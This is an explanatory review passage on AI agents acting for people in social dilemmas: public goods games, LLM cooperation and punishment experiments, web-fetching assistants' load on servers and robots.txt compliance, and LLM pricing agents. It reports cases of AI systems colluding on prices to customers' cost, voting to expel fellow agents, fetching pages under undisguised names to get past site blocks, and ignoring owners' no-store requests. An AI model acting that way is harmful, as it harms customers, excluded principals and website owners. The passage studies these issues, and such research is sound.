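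In another version, players could decide how often the agents around them cooperated. They made the agents contribute and gave nothing themselves, but contributing became no more or less attractive than before. Michigan State University's press release about the study, *Can AI make society less selfish?*, describes this as human players making the situation worse by handing cooperation over to AI. But the players were simulated, and they were no less willing to contribute than without the agents.

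### Punishment from a supposed machine

Makovi and colleagues also let some groups pay to punish or reward individual players. When only punishment was available, people raised their contributions to avoid it by about the same amount whether they thought their partners were people or machines. They still gave 1.0 to 4.2 tokens less when they thought they were playing with machines. Players rarely punished anyone, using about 2% of their opportunities to punish supposed people and 4% of those to punish supposed machines.

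Rewards alone didn't remove the machine penalty either. People who thought their partners were machines tended to contribute less after receiving two or three rewards, as if to see whether smaller contributions would earn the same rewards. When punishment was also available, this stopped and the machine penalty was no longer detectable. Makovi and colleagues noticed this pattern only after looking at the data, so it is a possible explanation that the experiment wasn't designed to test.

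People made the decisions that were labeled as a machine's, so the experiment doesn't show how players would respond to a program that punishes by a fixed rule. Such a program might fine players far more often, and people who worked out the rule could contribute just enough to avoid being fined.

Makovi and colleagues suggest that people may resent punishment less when it comes from a machine, because they don't see emotion or intention behind it. That could reduce the retaliation that makes punishment between people so damaging. But this may not hold for an AI agent that represents someone, because a neighbour who is fined can blame the person who told the agent to impose the fine.

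## Experiments with language models as delegates

In most of the mixed groups, researchers wrote the rule the artificial player followed. But someone who uses an AI agent usually gives it a short instruction in ordinary language, and a language model turns that into behaviour. Willis and colleagues studied this step by asking models for strategies and then having them play one another in groups of up to 256.

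### From one word to a program

Willis and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, which are small, cheap models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each model read the rules of a game, described in words a strategy with a given attitude, and then wrote the strategy as a short program. Half the requests specified the attitude with a word such as "collective" or "altruistic", and the other half with a word such as "selfish" or "opportunistic". The researchers collected 512 programs for each combination of model, game and attitude, or 9,216 in all.

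The programs make no further calls to a language model, so hundreds of them can play using little compute, and a user or developer can read a program before relying on it. After each round, a program is told only how many others cooperated, as it might be on an anonymous online service.

All three games lasted 20 rounds and allowed two actions. In the public goods game, each player had one token a round to keep or contribute, and the pot doubled. In the collective-risk game, everyone received 2 points in each round in which at least half the group contributed, and non-contributors got 1 point more. In the common-pool game, each player took either half or all of an equal share of the stock, which grew back completely if everyone took half but was gone for good if everyone took all.

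Many of the programs were conditional cooperators. In the public goods game, GPT's most typical collective program, the one closest to the average of its set, contributes in the first round and then whenever at least half the group, itself included, contributed in the previous round. Claude's is more forgiving and still contributes a quarter of the time when almost nobody else has. Gemini's stops when too few others contribute, but in each later round it has a 50% chance of trying again.

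Even the selfish programs would contribute under some conditions. GPT's typical one contributes nothing in the first two rounds, starts contributing if at least half the others have contributed twice in a row, and contributes nothing in the last round. After two bad rounds in a row, it permanently stops contributing. Four of these programs together never start cooperating, because each waits for the others. Gemini's selfish programs were much more likely to contribute in the first round, which is probably why groups made up entirely of them still did well.

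The table shows what one user would earn over 20 rounds in a group of four if everyone used one of GPT's two typical programs.

| Other players with the collective program | User's earnings with the collective program | User's earnings with the selfish program |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 41.5 |
| 2 | 38.5 | 40 |
| 1 | 37 | 20.5 |
| 0 | 19.5 | 20 |

The selfish program earns the user slightly more unless exactly one other player has the collective program. In that case, choosing the collective program gets the whole group cooperating and earns the user 16.5 tokens more. If 40% of users chose the collective program and groups formed at random, a user's choice would make this difference 43% of the time in a group of four. In a group of 64, it would do so about 3% of the time, too rarely to make up for the cost of contributing in the other groups.

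The models wrote different rules for the other two games. In the collective-risk game, many programs contributed when others didn't, much like the compensating agents that people configured for themselves. This is sensible, since contributions beyond those of half the group are wasted. In the common-pool game, the programs seemed to respond more to how much of the stock was left than to what other players had done, which makes them less likely to overfish in retaliation.

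### When users copy whoever earns more

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. In each generation, users played four games in random groups, then each compared their earnings with those of one other user. The more the other user had earned, the more likely the first was to copy that user's model and attitude. The probability was 50% if the two had earned the same and could not exceed 73%, so users often copied someone less successful. A few also changed at random. The results below are averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations.

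| Game | Users with a collective attitude, groups of 4 | Users with a collective attitude, groups of 64 | Welfare efficiency, groups of 4 | Welfare efficiency, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare efficiency is 0 at the lowest total the group could earn and 100% at the highest. At 4%, each player in the public goods game earns about 1.04 tokens a round instead of 2. The 23% in the collective-risk game is no better, because a group of 64 in which nobody ever contributes scores 24%. (The lowest score goes to groups that fall one contributor short.)

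Part of the difference between small and large groups comes from the payoffs. The pot doubles whatever the group's size, so for each token contributed, the contributor gets back half a token in a group of four but only a thirty-second of a token in a group of 64. Similarly, a user of the common pool who always takes a full share while everyone else holds back earns about 46 points over 20 rounds in a group of four and 79 in a group of 64, compared with 40 for holding back. A busy online service probably has payoffs more like those of the larger group, but the simulation doesn't show how much size would matter if the incentives stayed the same.

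The collective programs could work in large groups if enough users kept them. In the common-pool game, groups in which everyone used a collective program from Claude or GPT did well at every size. Gemini's collective programs reached only about 50% efficiency in groups of 64. In groups of four, however, Gemini did so well that 84% of the simulated users ended up with it, split about evenly between the two attitudes. A developer who tested only small groups could easily have chosen a model whose collective programs do worse in large ones.

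Real users may be loyal to a product, or never find out what others earn. The simulated users also couldn't agree on a rule or exclude anyone. Willis and colleagues got similar results when users played more games per generation. When users copied success more strongly, fewer generally kept a collective attitude, but large groups still did worse than small ones. The simulation covered only two group sizes. The result is best read as a warning about cooperative defaults. A developer can set one for all its customers, but some will change it or leave if selfish agents visibly earn more.

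### Overdrawing a shared battery

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, the models made a new choice each round instead of writing a program. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or Grok 4.3 shared an energy reserve, and each had instructions to keep its own household supplied. They preserved the reserve as long as the households' total demand did not exceed what it could renew. When demand exceeded that level by 10% or 20%, all three models overdrew the reserve. At 20%, the average reserve took five to seven rounds to fall below the level at which it refills fastest. The households then depended more on backup energy, and the battery deteriorated.

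In a calculation for the same reserve, even purely self-interested households preserved it if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. So the agents served their own principals badly by giving too little weight to later rounds. They also couldn't reciprocate towards individuals, because they couldn't see what the others had contributed or withdrawn. Telling each agent to protect its own household's supply over the whole period might have worked better, but the experiment didn't test that.

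### Do models reciprocate by default?

Early tests suggested that language models tended to cooperate less when they reasoned before answering. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, contributed in 96 of 100 one-shot public goods games when it answered directly, but in only 33 of 100 when it first worked through 15 reasoning steps. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 contributed in 20. Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed every time and its reasoning version only twice, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed, contributing in 99 games without reasoning and 93 with it.

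Free-riding earns the principal more in a one-shot game, so the reasoning models may have understood the payoffs better. But over ten rounds, groups of four copies of o1 earned an average of 740 points each, compared with 3,932 for groups of GPT-4o. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than the GPT-4o players, but groups earned less the more copies of o1 they had.

Newer models don't fall into such clear groups. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instructed six models to maximise their own points in one-shot games. The recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first, and only GPT-4o cooperated fairly often. Some of the older models' cooperation may have come from confusion. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) also gave models a game in which cooperating always earns more. Claude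 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost every time, while the older models were less consistent.

One-shot games can't test whether a model reciprocates. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers, mostly in games that the models knew would last ten rounds. The table shows how often some of these models cooperated after their partner cooperated or defected.

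| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 22% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 comes close to tit-for-tat, and the newer Gemini models also reciprocate but almost never forgive. All of them forgive far fewer than the one in three defections that a delegate can safely forgive with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs. If two delegates each forgave 4.5% of defections, one accidental defection would set off about 21 retaliations on average. These forgiveness rates include responses to partners that always defect, so the models may forgive more often after a single mistake.

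The models also differed in the last round, when the partner can no longer respond. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time, but Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Defecting in the last round gains the principal 2 points if the partner cooperates, though a partner who expects this may defect earlier. De Melo and colleagues also found that some newer models cooperated to the end while others systematically defected in the last round.

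A principal can't count on the next version of a model to behave the same way. In Affonso's tests, cooperation rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% with Gemini 3 Flash, and fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 6% with GPT-5 Mini. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. These overall rates are not directly comparable, because a reciprocator's cooperation rate depends heavily on its partners and the models didn't all face the same ones. Most of the smaller models played one another as well as fixed programs, while the frontier models played only fixed programs, once in each combination. Developers have since released newer models, so an assistant's current version needs its own test.

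### Long records and small changes of wording

A longer memory can make a delegate less cooperative, though it might be expected to help the delegate reciprocate. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found this in seven families of small open models. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds and could see either the last two rounds or the last 40. Before post-training, the further training that turns a model into an assistant, the longer record lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point on average. After training on example answers, the drop was about 8 points, and after further training on preferences or rewards, it was about 11.

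The experiment varied how many rounds the models could see, so it can't establish that remembered defections caused the drop. The models without post-training may also be a poor standard, because they barely responded to the incentives. When Liu and colleagues doubled the return on a contribution from 0.4 to 0.8, those models' contribution rate rose from 57% to 60%, while the fully trained models' rate rose from 31% to 42%. Still, a developer could try giving a delegate a shorter record, since many reciprocal rules need only the previous round.

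The design of an interface can also affect what agents choose. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.4, how much to take from a shared resource or contribute to a common target. The models were more likely to choose a number if the form already contained it, even when that number harmed the group. Whether a given model followed the number could depend on the wording, and a phrase that stressed the freedom to choose weakened the effect. The GPT models answered without reasoning first, and reasoning might change the result. But whoever designs a service's request form may influence how much agents take or contribute without the knowledge of the people they represent.

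Changing a prompt can alter how much a model cooperates even when the change adds no information. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, swapped the order in which a prompt listed the two actions of a prisoner's dilemma. This lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B, a small open model. Most such changes had little effect, but a developer can't know in advance which ones will have a large effect.

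A principal's choice of word also matters, sometimes for good reason. In Willis and colleagues' common-pool game, all three models wrote programs for the word "collective" that resembled the selfish programs more than those for "altruistic", "benevolent" or "prosocial" did. This may be a reasonable reading of the word, because a group earns the most in this game if everyone holds back until the last round and then takes everything, and three-quarters of the situations they compared came from the last round. An altruistic agent might leave the stock alone even when nobody could use it later.

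### Rewards and punishment

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted the human experiment in which players choose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each round, every player had 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a pot, which multiplied contributions by 1.6. Players also had another 20 tokens to keep or, in the group with sanctions, spend on other players. Each token spent this way either gave another player 1 token or took away 3. Players earned 40 tokens a round if nobody contributed and 52 if everyone contributed the full 20.

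| Model | Average contribution | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
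| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The first four models don't reason before answering, and three of them almost always chose rewards over punishments. People in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded. A reward moves a token from one player to another, which leaves the group's total unchanged, whereas each token spent on punishment destroys 4. That helps explain why GPT-4o earned the most without contributing the most. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed almost as much as GPT-4o and should have earned about 47.5 tokens a round without sanctions. It earned 37, less than it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

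The two o1 models often free-rode, but o3-mini at medium effort never did, so reasoning didn't always lead to free-riding. It's also uncertain whether rewards sustained the older models' contributions. The three that relied on rewards chose the group with sanctions more than 97% of the time, so there is little data on how they behaved in the group without sanctions. GPT-4o also contributed readily in Li and Shirado's game, which had no rewards.

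Bin Tareaf tested punishment alone in twelve small open models, with groups of four and the usual payoffs. For nine of the models, he could compare contributions with and without the option to punish. In four of these, the option lowered last-round contributions, by up to 53% of the endowment. Punishment usually raises contributions among people.

Contributions fell most among the models that spent the most on punishment, and didn't change among the two that never punished. In the typical case, players spent 2.5 tokens each per round on punishment. Including the targets' losses, the group lost 10 tokens per player per round, while full cooperation gains only 12. Bin Tareaf concludes that these models respond to punishment in the opposite way to people. But players could also have punished more because contributions were already falling.

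High initial contributions may be another part of the explanation. Without punishment, eight of the eleven models with enough data gave at least 78% of their endowment in the last round, so punishment had few free-riders to deter and contributions had little room to rise. Much of the punishment must have fallen on players who were already contributing a good deal, and they may have taken it as a reason to give less. Testing this would require an experiment that controlled who was fined and for what.

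Neither study predicts how a current frontier model would use punishment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and since then some developers' models have become more cooperative and others' less. Bin Tareaf chose models small enough for a single consumer graphics card, and the only one trained to reason finished too few public goods games for its results to count. He says his results don't establish how frontier models behave. Even among the older models, reasoning had no consistent effect on punishment. In Li and Shirado's games, o1 punished less than GPT-4o, but in some games the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished more than the versions without reasoning. A developer who wants an assistant to impose fines would have to test that assistant and measure earnings as well as contributions.

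### Contracts, mediators and reputations

A platform can change what agents are able to agree on instead of changing the agents themselves. Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in four games with two or three players, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model, each instructed to maximise its own points.

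With repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. With reputation, they met new partners each round and could see what those partners had done recently. In one version, they could also see how the partners' own partners had behaved. A mediator is a program that acts for every player who hands over the decision. It can, for example, cooperate if every player has handed over the decision and defect otherwise, like the flexible lawyers in the theory of commitment. A contract sets payments between players that depend on what each one does. The agents proposed mediators and contracts and voted on which to use, but each agent could decline the mediator or contract that won.

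The scores below range from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues let the more successful models become more common over 1,000 steps.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the partners' partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partners' own record only | 32% | – |
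| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The four-player game with 20 tokens each shows why contracts succeed. A free-rider gains 12 tokens, so a contract that makes any free-rider pay the others 13 makes contributing the better choice, whatever the others do. Unlike a fine in the punishment experiments, the payment goes to the contributors. In Tewolde and colleagues' three-player public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection in every case.

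Reputation worked poorly, although in theory it can sustain full cooperation in these games. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record, so a good record brought little benefit. They defected against 80% to 100% of partners who had just defected, apparently with little regard for whether that defection was justified. Giving the models more information about their partners' partners made the results slightly worse. A platform that only publishes its users' records may therefore get much less cooperation than the theory of indirect reciprocity suggests, at least from models like these.

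Selection helped cooperation here but nearly destroyed it in Willis and colleagues' large groups. The difference isn't surprising, because an agent that defects against one or two others soon loses their cooperation or has to pay under a contract, whereas in an anonymous group of 64 its partners may not notice. Tewolde and colleagues' experiments also had no "collective" agents for selfish ones to displace, since every model was already trying to maximise its own points.

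A high group score doesn't guarantee that each principal does well. Under contracts, before selection, the non-reasoning version of Gemini averaged 114% on the scale above, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude averaged 56%, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes too nice. An agent that negotiates contracts for someone needs to recognise bad offers as well as cooperate.

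Contracts also require someone to verify each player's actions and enforce the payments, which is feasible for a shared battery with a meter in every flat. On an anonymous service with thousands of users, a mediator is more realistic because the operator could schedule requests for all the agents that hand over control. But the groups in this experiment had at most three players. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that the same tools could help agents collude against outsiders.

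### Agents that write their own laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents make rules for a simulated fishery. Five copies of a model fished a shared lake for 12 rounds, and each needed 7 units of fish a round to survive. After fishing, they could talk and propose laws written as short programs, for example to limit catches, impose penalties or share out savings. A software check tested each law and showed its immediate effects before the agents voted. A law that won a majority applied automatically from then on, so no agent had to use its own resources to punish offenders.

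Rehm ran eight models five times each. When the lake could provide 50 units a round and the agents needed only 35, the group lasted to the end with nobody starving in 21 of 40 runs without self-made laws and 30 of 40 runs with them. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3.5% of the time, or 21% after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made. This is encouraging but not firm evidence that such laws help.

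In a harsher version, the lake's sustainable yield fell to 28 units, 7 fewer than five agents needed. Someone starved in every run without laws and in all but one of the 40 runs with them. Giving the group 100 units of savings at the start raised the number of runs without starvation to 11, and all five agents remained in ten of those. The savings were enough to cover the shortfall, which could never exceed 84 units over the whole game if the agents fished sustainably, but most groups did not use them well enough.

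Letting the agents reason at greater length also raised the number of successful runs to 11, but in a very different way. In all 11, the group voted to expel one or more members before anyone starved. These runs are successes by Rehm's measure, but the principal of an expelled agent loses all access. A policy that improves the group's welfare this way could easily fail the standard that everyone affected could accept it.

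Agents' votes depended heavily on how the ballot presented a law. In a controlled test with a single law, agents approved an expulsion 8% of the time when the ballot's preview named the agent it would remove immediately. They approved it 55% of the time when the same removal would happen only in a later crisis and the preview therefore showed no effect. Giving them the full program to read didn't close the gap. Before an agent votes on a rule that could cut someone off, its principal should be able to see whom the rule would affect in a shortage, including whether it could affect the principal.

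## Observations of deployed software on shared resources

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the game and could see every move. Outside the laboratory, there are still few documented cases of people's own AI agents sharing a resource. The closest examples are AI assistants that fetch web pages to answer questions, because many users' assistants draw on the same servers. There is more evidence about crawlers, which copy websites in bulk, and about programs that set prices. But outside observers seldom know a deployed program's policy, what its principal asked for, or what would have happened without it.

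### Fetching a page for one user

In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) studied how assistants treat the servers they read from. The researchers asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI about pages on two websites the researchers ran, and logged every request the sites received. The table shows how many requests one question caused.

| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
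|---|---|---|---|
| Typical question (median) | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Temporary server error | 3–8 | 1 | 5–7 |
| Page forbidden or missing | 1 | 1 | 4–14 |

A busy server can also specify how many seconds a visitor should wait before trying again. Chen and colleagues' servers specified ten seconds, and none of the three services waited and then retried. After one type of error, OpenAI's software tried again too soon. Anthropic's never tried again, and xAI's sent its usual burst of overlapping requests.

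Anthropic's software puts the least load on a struggling server, but this leaves its users worse off. It stopped looking for an answer after a single failure, and the service then stored that failure and kept reporting the page as broken for up to 11 hours after the page had recovered. Waiting ten seconds and trying once more would probably have been better for the user and hardly worse for the website.

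All three services also reused a page fetched for one customer to answer other customers' questions. If a hundred people ask about the same page within a few minutes, the website may receive only one request, but users sometimes get outdated information. Corrections took about half an hour to appear in OpenAI's answers and a day or more to appear in those of the other two. A personal agent working alone couldn't reduce the load this way, so some of the most useful restraint may have to come from the company that runs the assistants.

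Nobody can tell from the logs why a company chose its policy. Anthropic may limit retries out of consideration for websites or to save money. Its policy also changed during the study. Its software had ignored requests from the owners of test pages not to store copies, but in mid-October 2026 it began to fetch a fresh copy of those pages.

### A voluntary rule

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that automated visitors may read. *terms.txt* (2026) points out that the file doesn't control access, so each visitor's operator decides whether to follow it. OpenAI says the rules may not apply to the software that fetches pages for ChatGPT users, because a person starts each request. Anthropic says its software follows the rules for those requests too. The two companies disagree about whether software acting for a person should be treated like that person or like any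 other automated visitor.

In Chen and colleagues' test, the researchers saw only Anthropic's software request the file, and software that doesn't read the file can't follow its rules. The test sites allowed every visitor, so the researchers couldn't observe whether any software would enter a forbidden page. They also couldn't have recognised a request for the file from xAI's software, because it looks like an ordinary browser.

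In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether bots stay off forbidden pages. They gave a busy university website three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt, each for two weeks. The table shows the share of bots' behaviour that complied.

| Type of bot | Wait 30 seconds between pages | Read only one part of the site | Stay out entirely |
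|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| AI data scrapers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| Average of all types, including non-AI bots | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Bots complied less when complying meant giving up more. The first column probably overstates compliance, because a bot that visited only once counted as having waited. About a third of the bots never read the file while either stricter version was in place. Some violations, however, may have come from impostors using a well-known bot's name.

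Kim and colleagues list only one assistant individually, ChatGPT's. In early 2025 it obeyed the complete ban, and OpenAI had promised to respect the file. In autumn 2026 Chen and colleagues never saw it request the file. If OpenAI changed its policy in between, the change applied to all its users at once, and few of them probably noticed.

### Sanctions from the owner

Bandwidth use at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had risen by 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots. Bots also crawled the foundation's bug tracker and the platform where its programmers review code. A post by the foundation that The Signpost (2025) reprinted attributes 65% of its most expensive traffic to bots, while Chen and colleagues report that bots make only about 35% of page views. Per page view, bots therefore caused about three and a half times as much of this expensive traffic as people did.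 People mostly read popular pages, which nearby servers store, while bots also request obscure pages that only the main data centres hold.

Smaller institutions report similar trouble. In *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*, a 2025 survey of online cultural collections, 39 of 43 respondents had seen traffic increase, and 27 of those blamed bots gathering AI training data. Institutions with problems were more likely to respond, so the share among all institutions is probably lower.

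Owners have responded by blocking bots, limiting how many requests each visitor can send, setting computational puzzles and asking for payment. In most punishment experiments, players fined one another, but here the resource's owner imposes the sanction. An owner who blocks a crawler benefits directly from the lighter load and has no reason to leave the job to someone else, which largely removes the problem of second-order free-riding. The owner still has to identify which visitor to sanction.

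In May 2026, a public service for querying Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, partly failed for almost four days. At the worst point, half of all outside requests timed out, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). According to the engineers' notes in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), limiting requests didn't end the outage sooner because they based their first limits on a sample of one in every 128 requests to all Wikimedia sites. A program that sent 1,000 queries would appear in such a sample only about eight times. The sample missed one important scraper, which the engineers found only when they examined the service's own logs after the weekend.

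Meanwhile, the limits had restricted legitimate users. The overloaded database also had its own automatic limit, which rejected updates from Wikimedia's indexing program. The data then became out of date, which triggered another safeguard that slowed requests to Wikidata itself. These safeguards had the same flaw as a player who stops contributing because of one free-rider, since they reduced service for programs that had done nothing wrong.

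In October 2026 Wikimedia announced that agents operated by OpenAI had sent its sites millions of requests and may have contributed to an outage (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). However, Wikimedia's technical account attributes the outage to scrapers without naming OpenAI, and Novaknown notes that the service was already fragile. It is therefore unclear whether the outage would have happened without OpenAI's agents. The announcement also attributes the agents to OpenAI, not to its customers, so this isn't a case of many people's assistants competing for a service.

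Even when an agent belongs to one person, outsiders may not know whether the agent or its owner made a particular decision. After Wikipedia banned a man's AI agent in 2026, the agent wrote about the experience. Gizmodo reports that the man later said he "might have suggested" this. Without that admission, readers could have assumed the agent chose to write about the ban on its own.

### Costs for bystanders

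In June 2026, a user who kept finding ways around request limits slowed down a public service for scholarly records, according to Crossref's *Degraded performance on Public and Polite REST API* (2026). The slowdown also affected the "polite" pool, which is meant for users who identify themselves. Crossref doesn't say whether the user was running an AI agent.

Countermeasures can harm people too. In January 2026 a hasty block at Wikimedia rejected requests from someone whose program made just two an hour. *Did AI Crawlers Kill SPARQL Federation?* warns that new limits on public databases have broken many queries that combine several databases, because these queries send many small requests in quick succession. Wikimedia's staff have discussed an exception for such queries. *terms.txt* warns that publishers who use robots.txt to keep out companies that train AI often also shut out archives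 and researchers.

Puzzles make each visitor's computer do a little work before it receives a page. If the work takes one second, a reader hardly notices, but a crawler fetching a million pages needs 278 hours of processor time. That may deter a careless operator, but a large AI company could easily pay for that much computing. The puzzles usually run as JavaScript in the visitor's browser, and Chen and colleagues saw no sign that any of the three assistants' software runs JavaScript. A puzzle could therefore block an assistant fetching one page for one person, yet let through a crawler that uses a full browser.

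*terms.txt* proposes a system for agreeing on terms and paying, which would compensate website owners instead of just keeping visitors out. But a website that charges per request earns the same from each request whether the assistant uses the page for one answer or a thousand.

Most of these measures work best against visitors who identify themselves. OpenAI's and Anthropic's software identifies itself, so an owner can easily block it. xAI's requests carried browser names and came from over a thousand networks. *terms.txt* cites a 2025 report in which Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, said that the AI search company Perplexity had fetched pages under undeclared names from sites that had barred its declared crawler. If owners punish only the visitors they can recognise, a delegate may serve its principal better by hiding its identity. Owners could reduce that incentive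 by giving identified visitors a reliable allowance instead of blocking them.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

More cooperation among users of a shared server would mostly be welcome, but cooperation among sellers can harm their customers. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated competing sellers that used learning programs to set prices. Each program estimated the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given the prices both sellers had just charged, and revised its estimates after every period. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

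The programs learned to charge more than competitive prices. According to the summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), they kept prices there by punishing cuts. If one seller lowered its price, the other did too, and later both returned to the high price. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that the punishment faded over several periods. The policy resembles tit-for-tat.

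Suppose two shops each buy an item for $6 and sell 100 a week at $10. If their programs keep the price at $12.20 and each shop then sells 90, each earns $158 more a week. Each shop's customers lose more than that, about $209, counting the higher price and the purchases they no longer make.

Assad and colleagues (2024) looked for such effects at German fuel stations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports that margins rose in local markets with two competing firms after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This fits reciprocity, which needs a partner. But the researchers couldn't see the rules the software followed, and they had to infer which stations used it by looking for sudden changes in their pricing.

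High prices alone don't prove that programs reciprocate. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple program that learned only from its own profits and ignored its rival's price. When two copies competed, the price stayed 93% of the way from cost to the highest price allowed. Most other simple learning programs ended up near the competitive price. To tell whether a seller's program punishes price cuts, an investigator would need to see what it does after a rival cuts its price, or test the program directly.

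### Language models as sellers

Companies have begun to use language models to set prices. These uses are too recent to have produced much public data, according to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026). The evidence so far comes from simulated markets.

Fish and colleagues told models to maximise long-term profit and showed them every seller's past prices, but didn't suggest cooperating or avoiding price wars. The models still set prices well above the competitive level, and each tended to respond to a rival's low price by charging low prices for several periods. To test whether reasoning about price wars affected pricing, the researchers reset a simulation and inserted reasoning about avoiding them. The models then charged substantially more. GPT-5.2, a newer model, also set high prices.

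Keppo and colleagues tested how easily this cooperation breaks down, mostly with DeepSeek-R1, an open model.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| Two patient sellers, one using a smaller model | 21% |
| One patient and one short-sighted seller | 10% |
| Two sellers with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
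| Five patient sellers | 3% |

The conditions that make reciprocity difficult on a shared resource also make it harder for sellers to keep prices high together, which protects customers. A short-sighted seller cares little about future punishment, and a seller with poor data can't reliably detect a rival's price cut. Larger groups also struggle to cooperate, although three sellers raised prices further than two did.

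How a company sets up the model also matters. In Bichler and colleagues' simulations, models that saw rivals' past prices and chose a new price every period could keep prices high. Pairs of models that worked from summaries and revised their pricing plans only every 25 or 50 periods moved towards competitive prices. A regulator who checked only the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

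### The legal position

In the United States and the European Union, competitors may not agree to keep prices high. But it is generally legal for a seller to adjust its prices in response to its rivals' public prices. Two pricing agents could therefore harm customers by reciprocating each other's high prices without making an illegal agreement.

The law is clearer when sellers share private information. *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) describes RealPage, whose software recommended rents to many large American landlords. Critics argue that the landlords coordinated through RealPage without dealing directly with one another. Keppo and colleagues say that the US Department of Justice's case against the company targeted this information-sharing. In their own results, sellers with unequal data cooperated less, which suggests why targeting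 it could help.

A company can't assume it is safe just because it never asked its agent to collude. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior official at the Department of Justice, who said in 2026: "'The model did it' is not compliance." Keppo and colleagues found that models respond to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. A developer could therefore include one by default, but principals who want the highest profit might remove it.

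The form of the penalty also matters. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) cites a model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which fixed fines don't change the price a cartel eventually charges. Once sellers have decided to risk the fine, it costs them the same however much they charge. Damages grow with the overcharge, so they give sellers a reason to keep prices lower even if they continue to collude.

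## Ethical arguments and developers' published rules

Competition law forbids some agreements between sellers, but the law rarely settles how much electricity one household's agent should leave in a shared battery. Philosophers have long argued about similar choices that people face, and some companies that build assistants now publish rules for how their products should treat others.

### Cooperating with cooperators

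David Gauthier defended conditional cooperation on grounds of self-interest in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He distinguished straightforward maximisers, who do whatever benefits them most at each moment, from constrained maximisers, who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate, even if defecting would benefit them more. He assumed that people can often, though not always, tell which kind they are dealing with.

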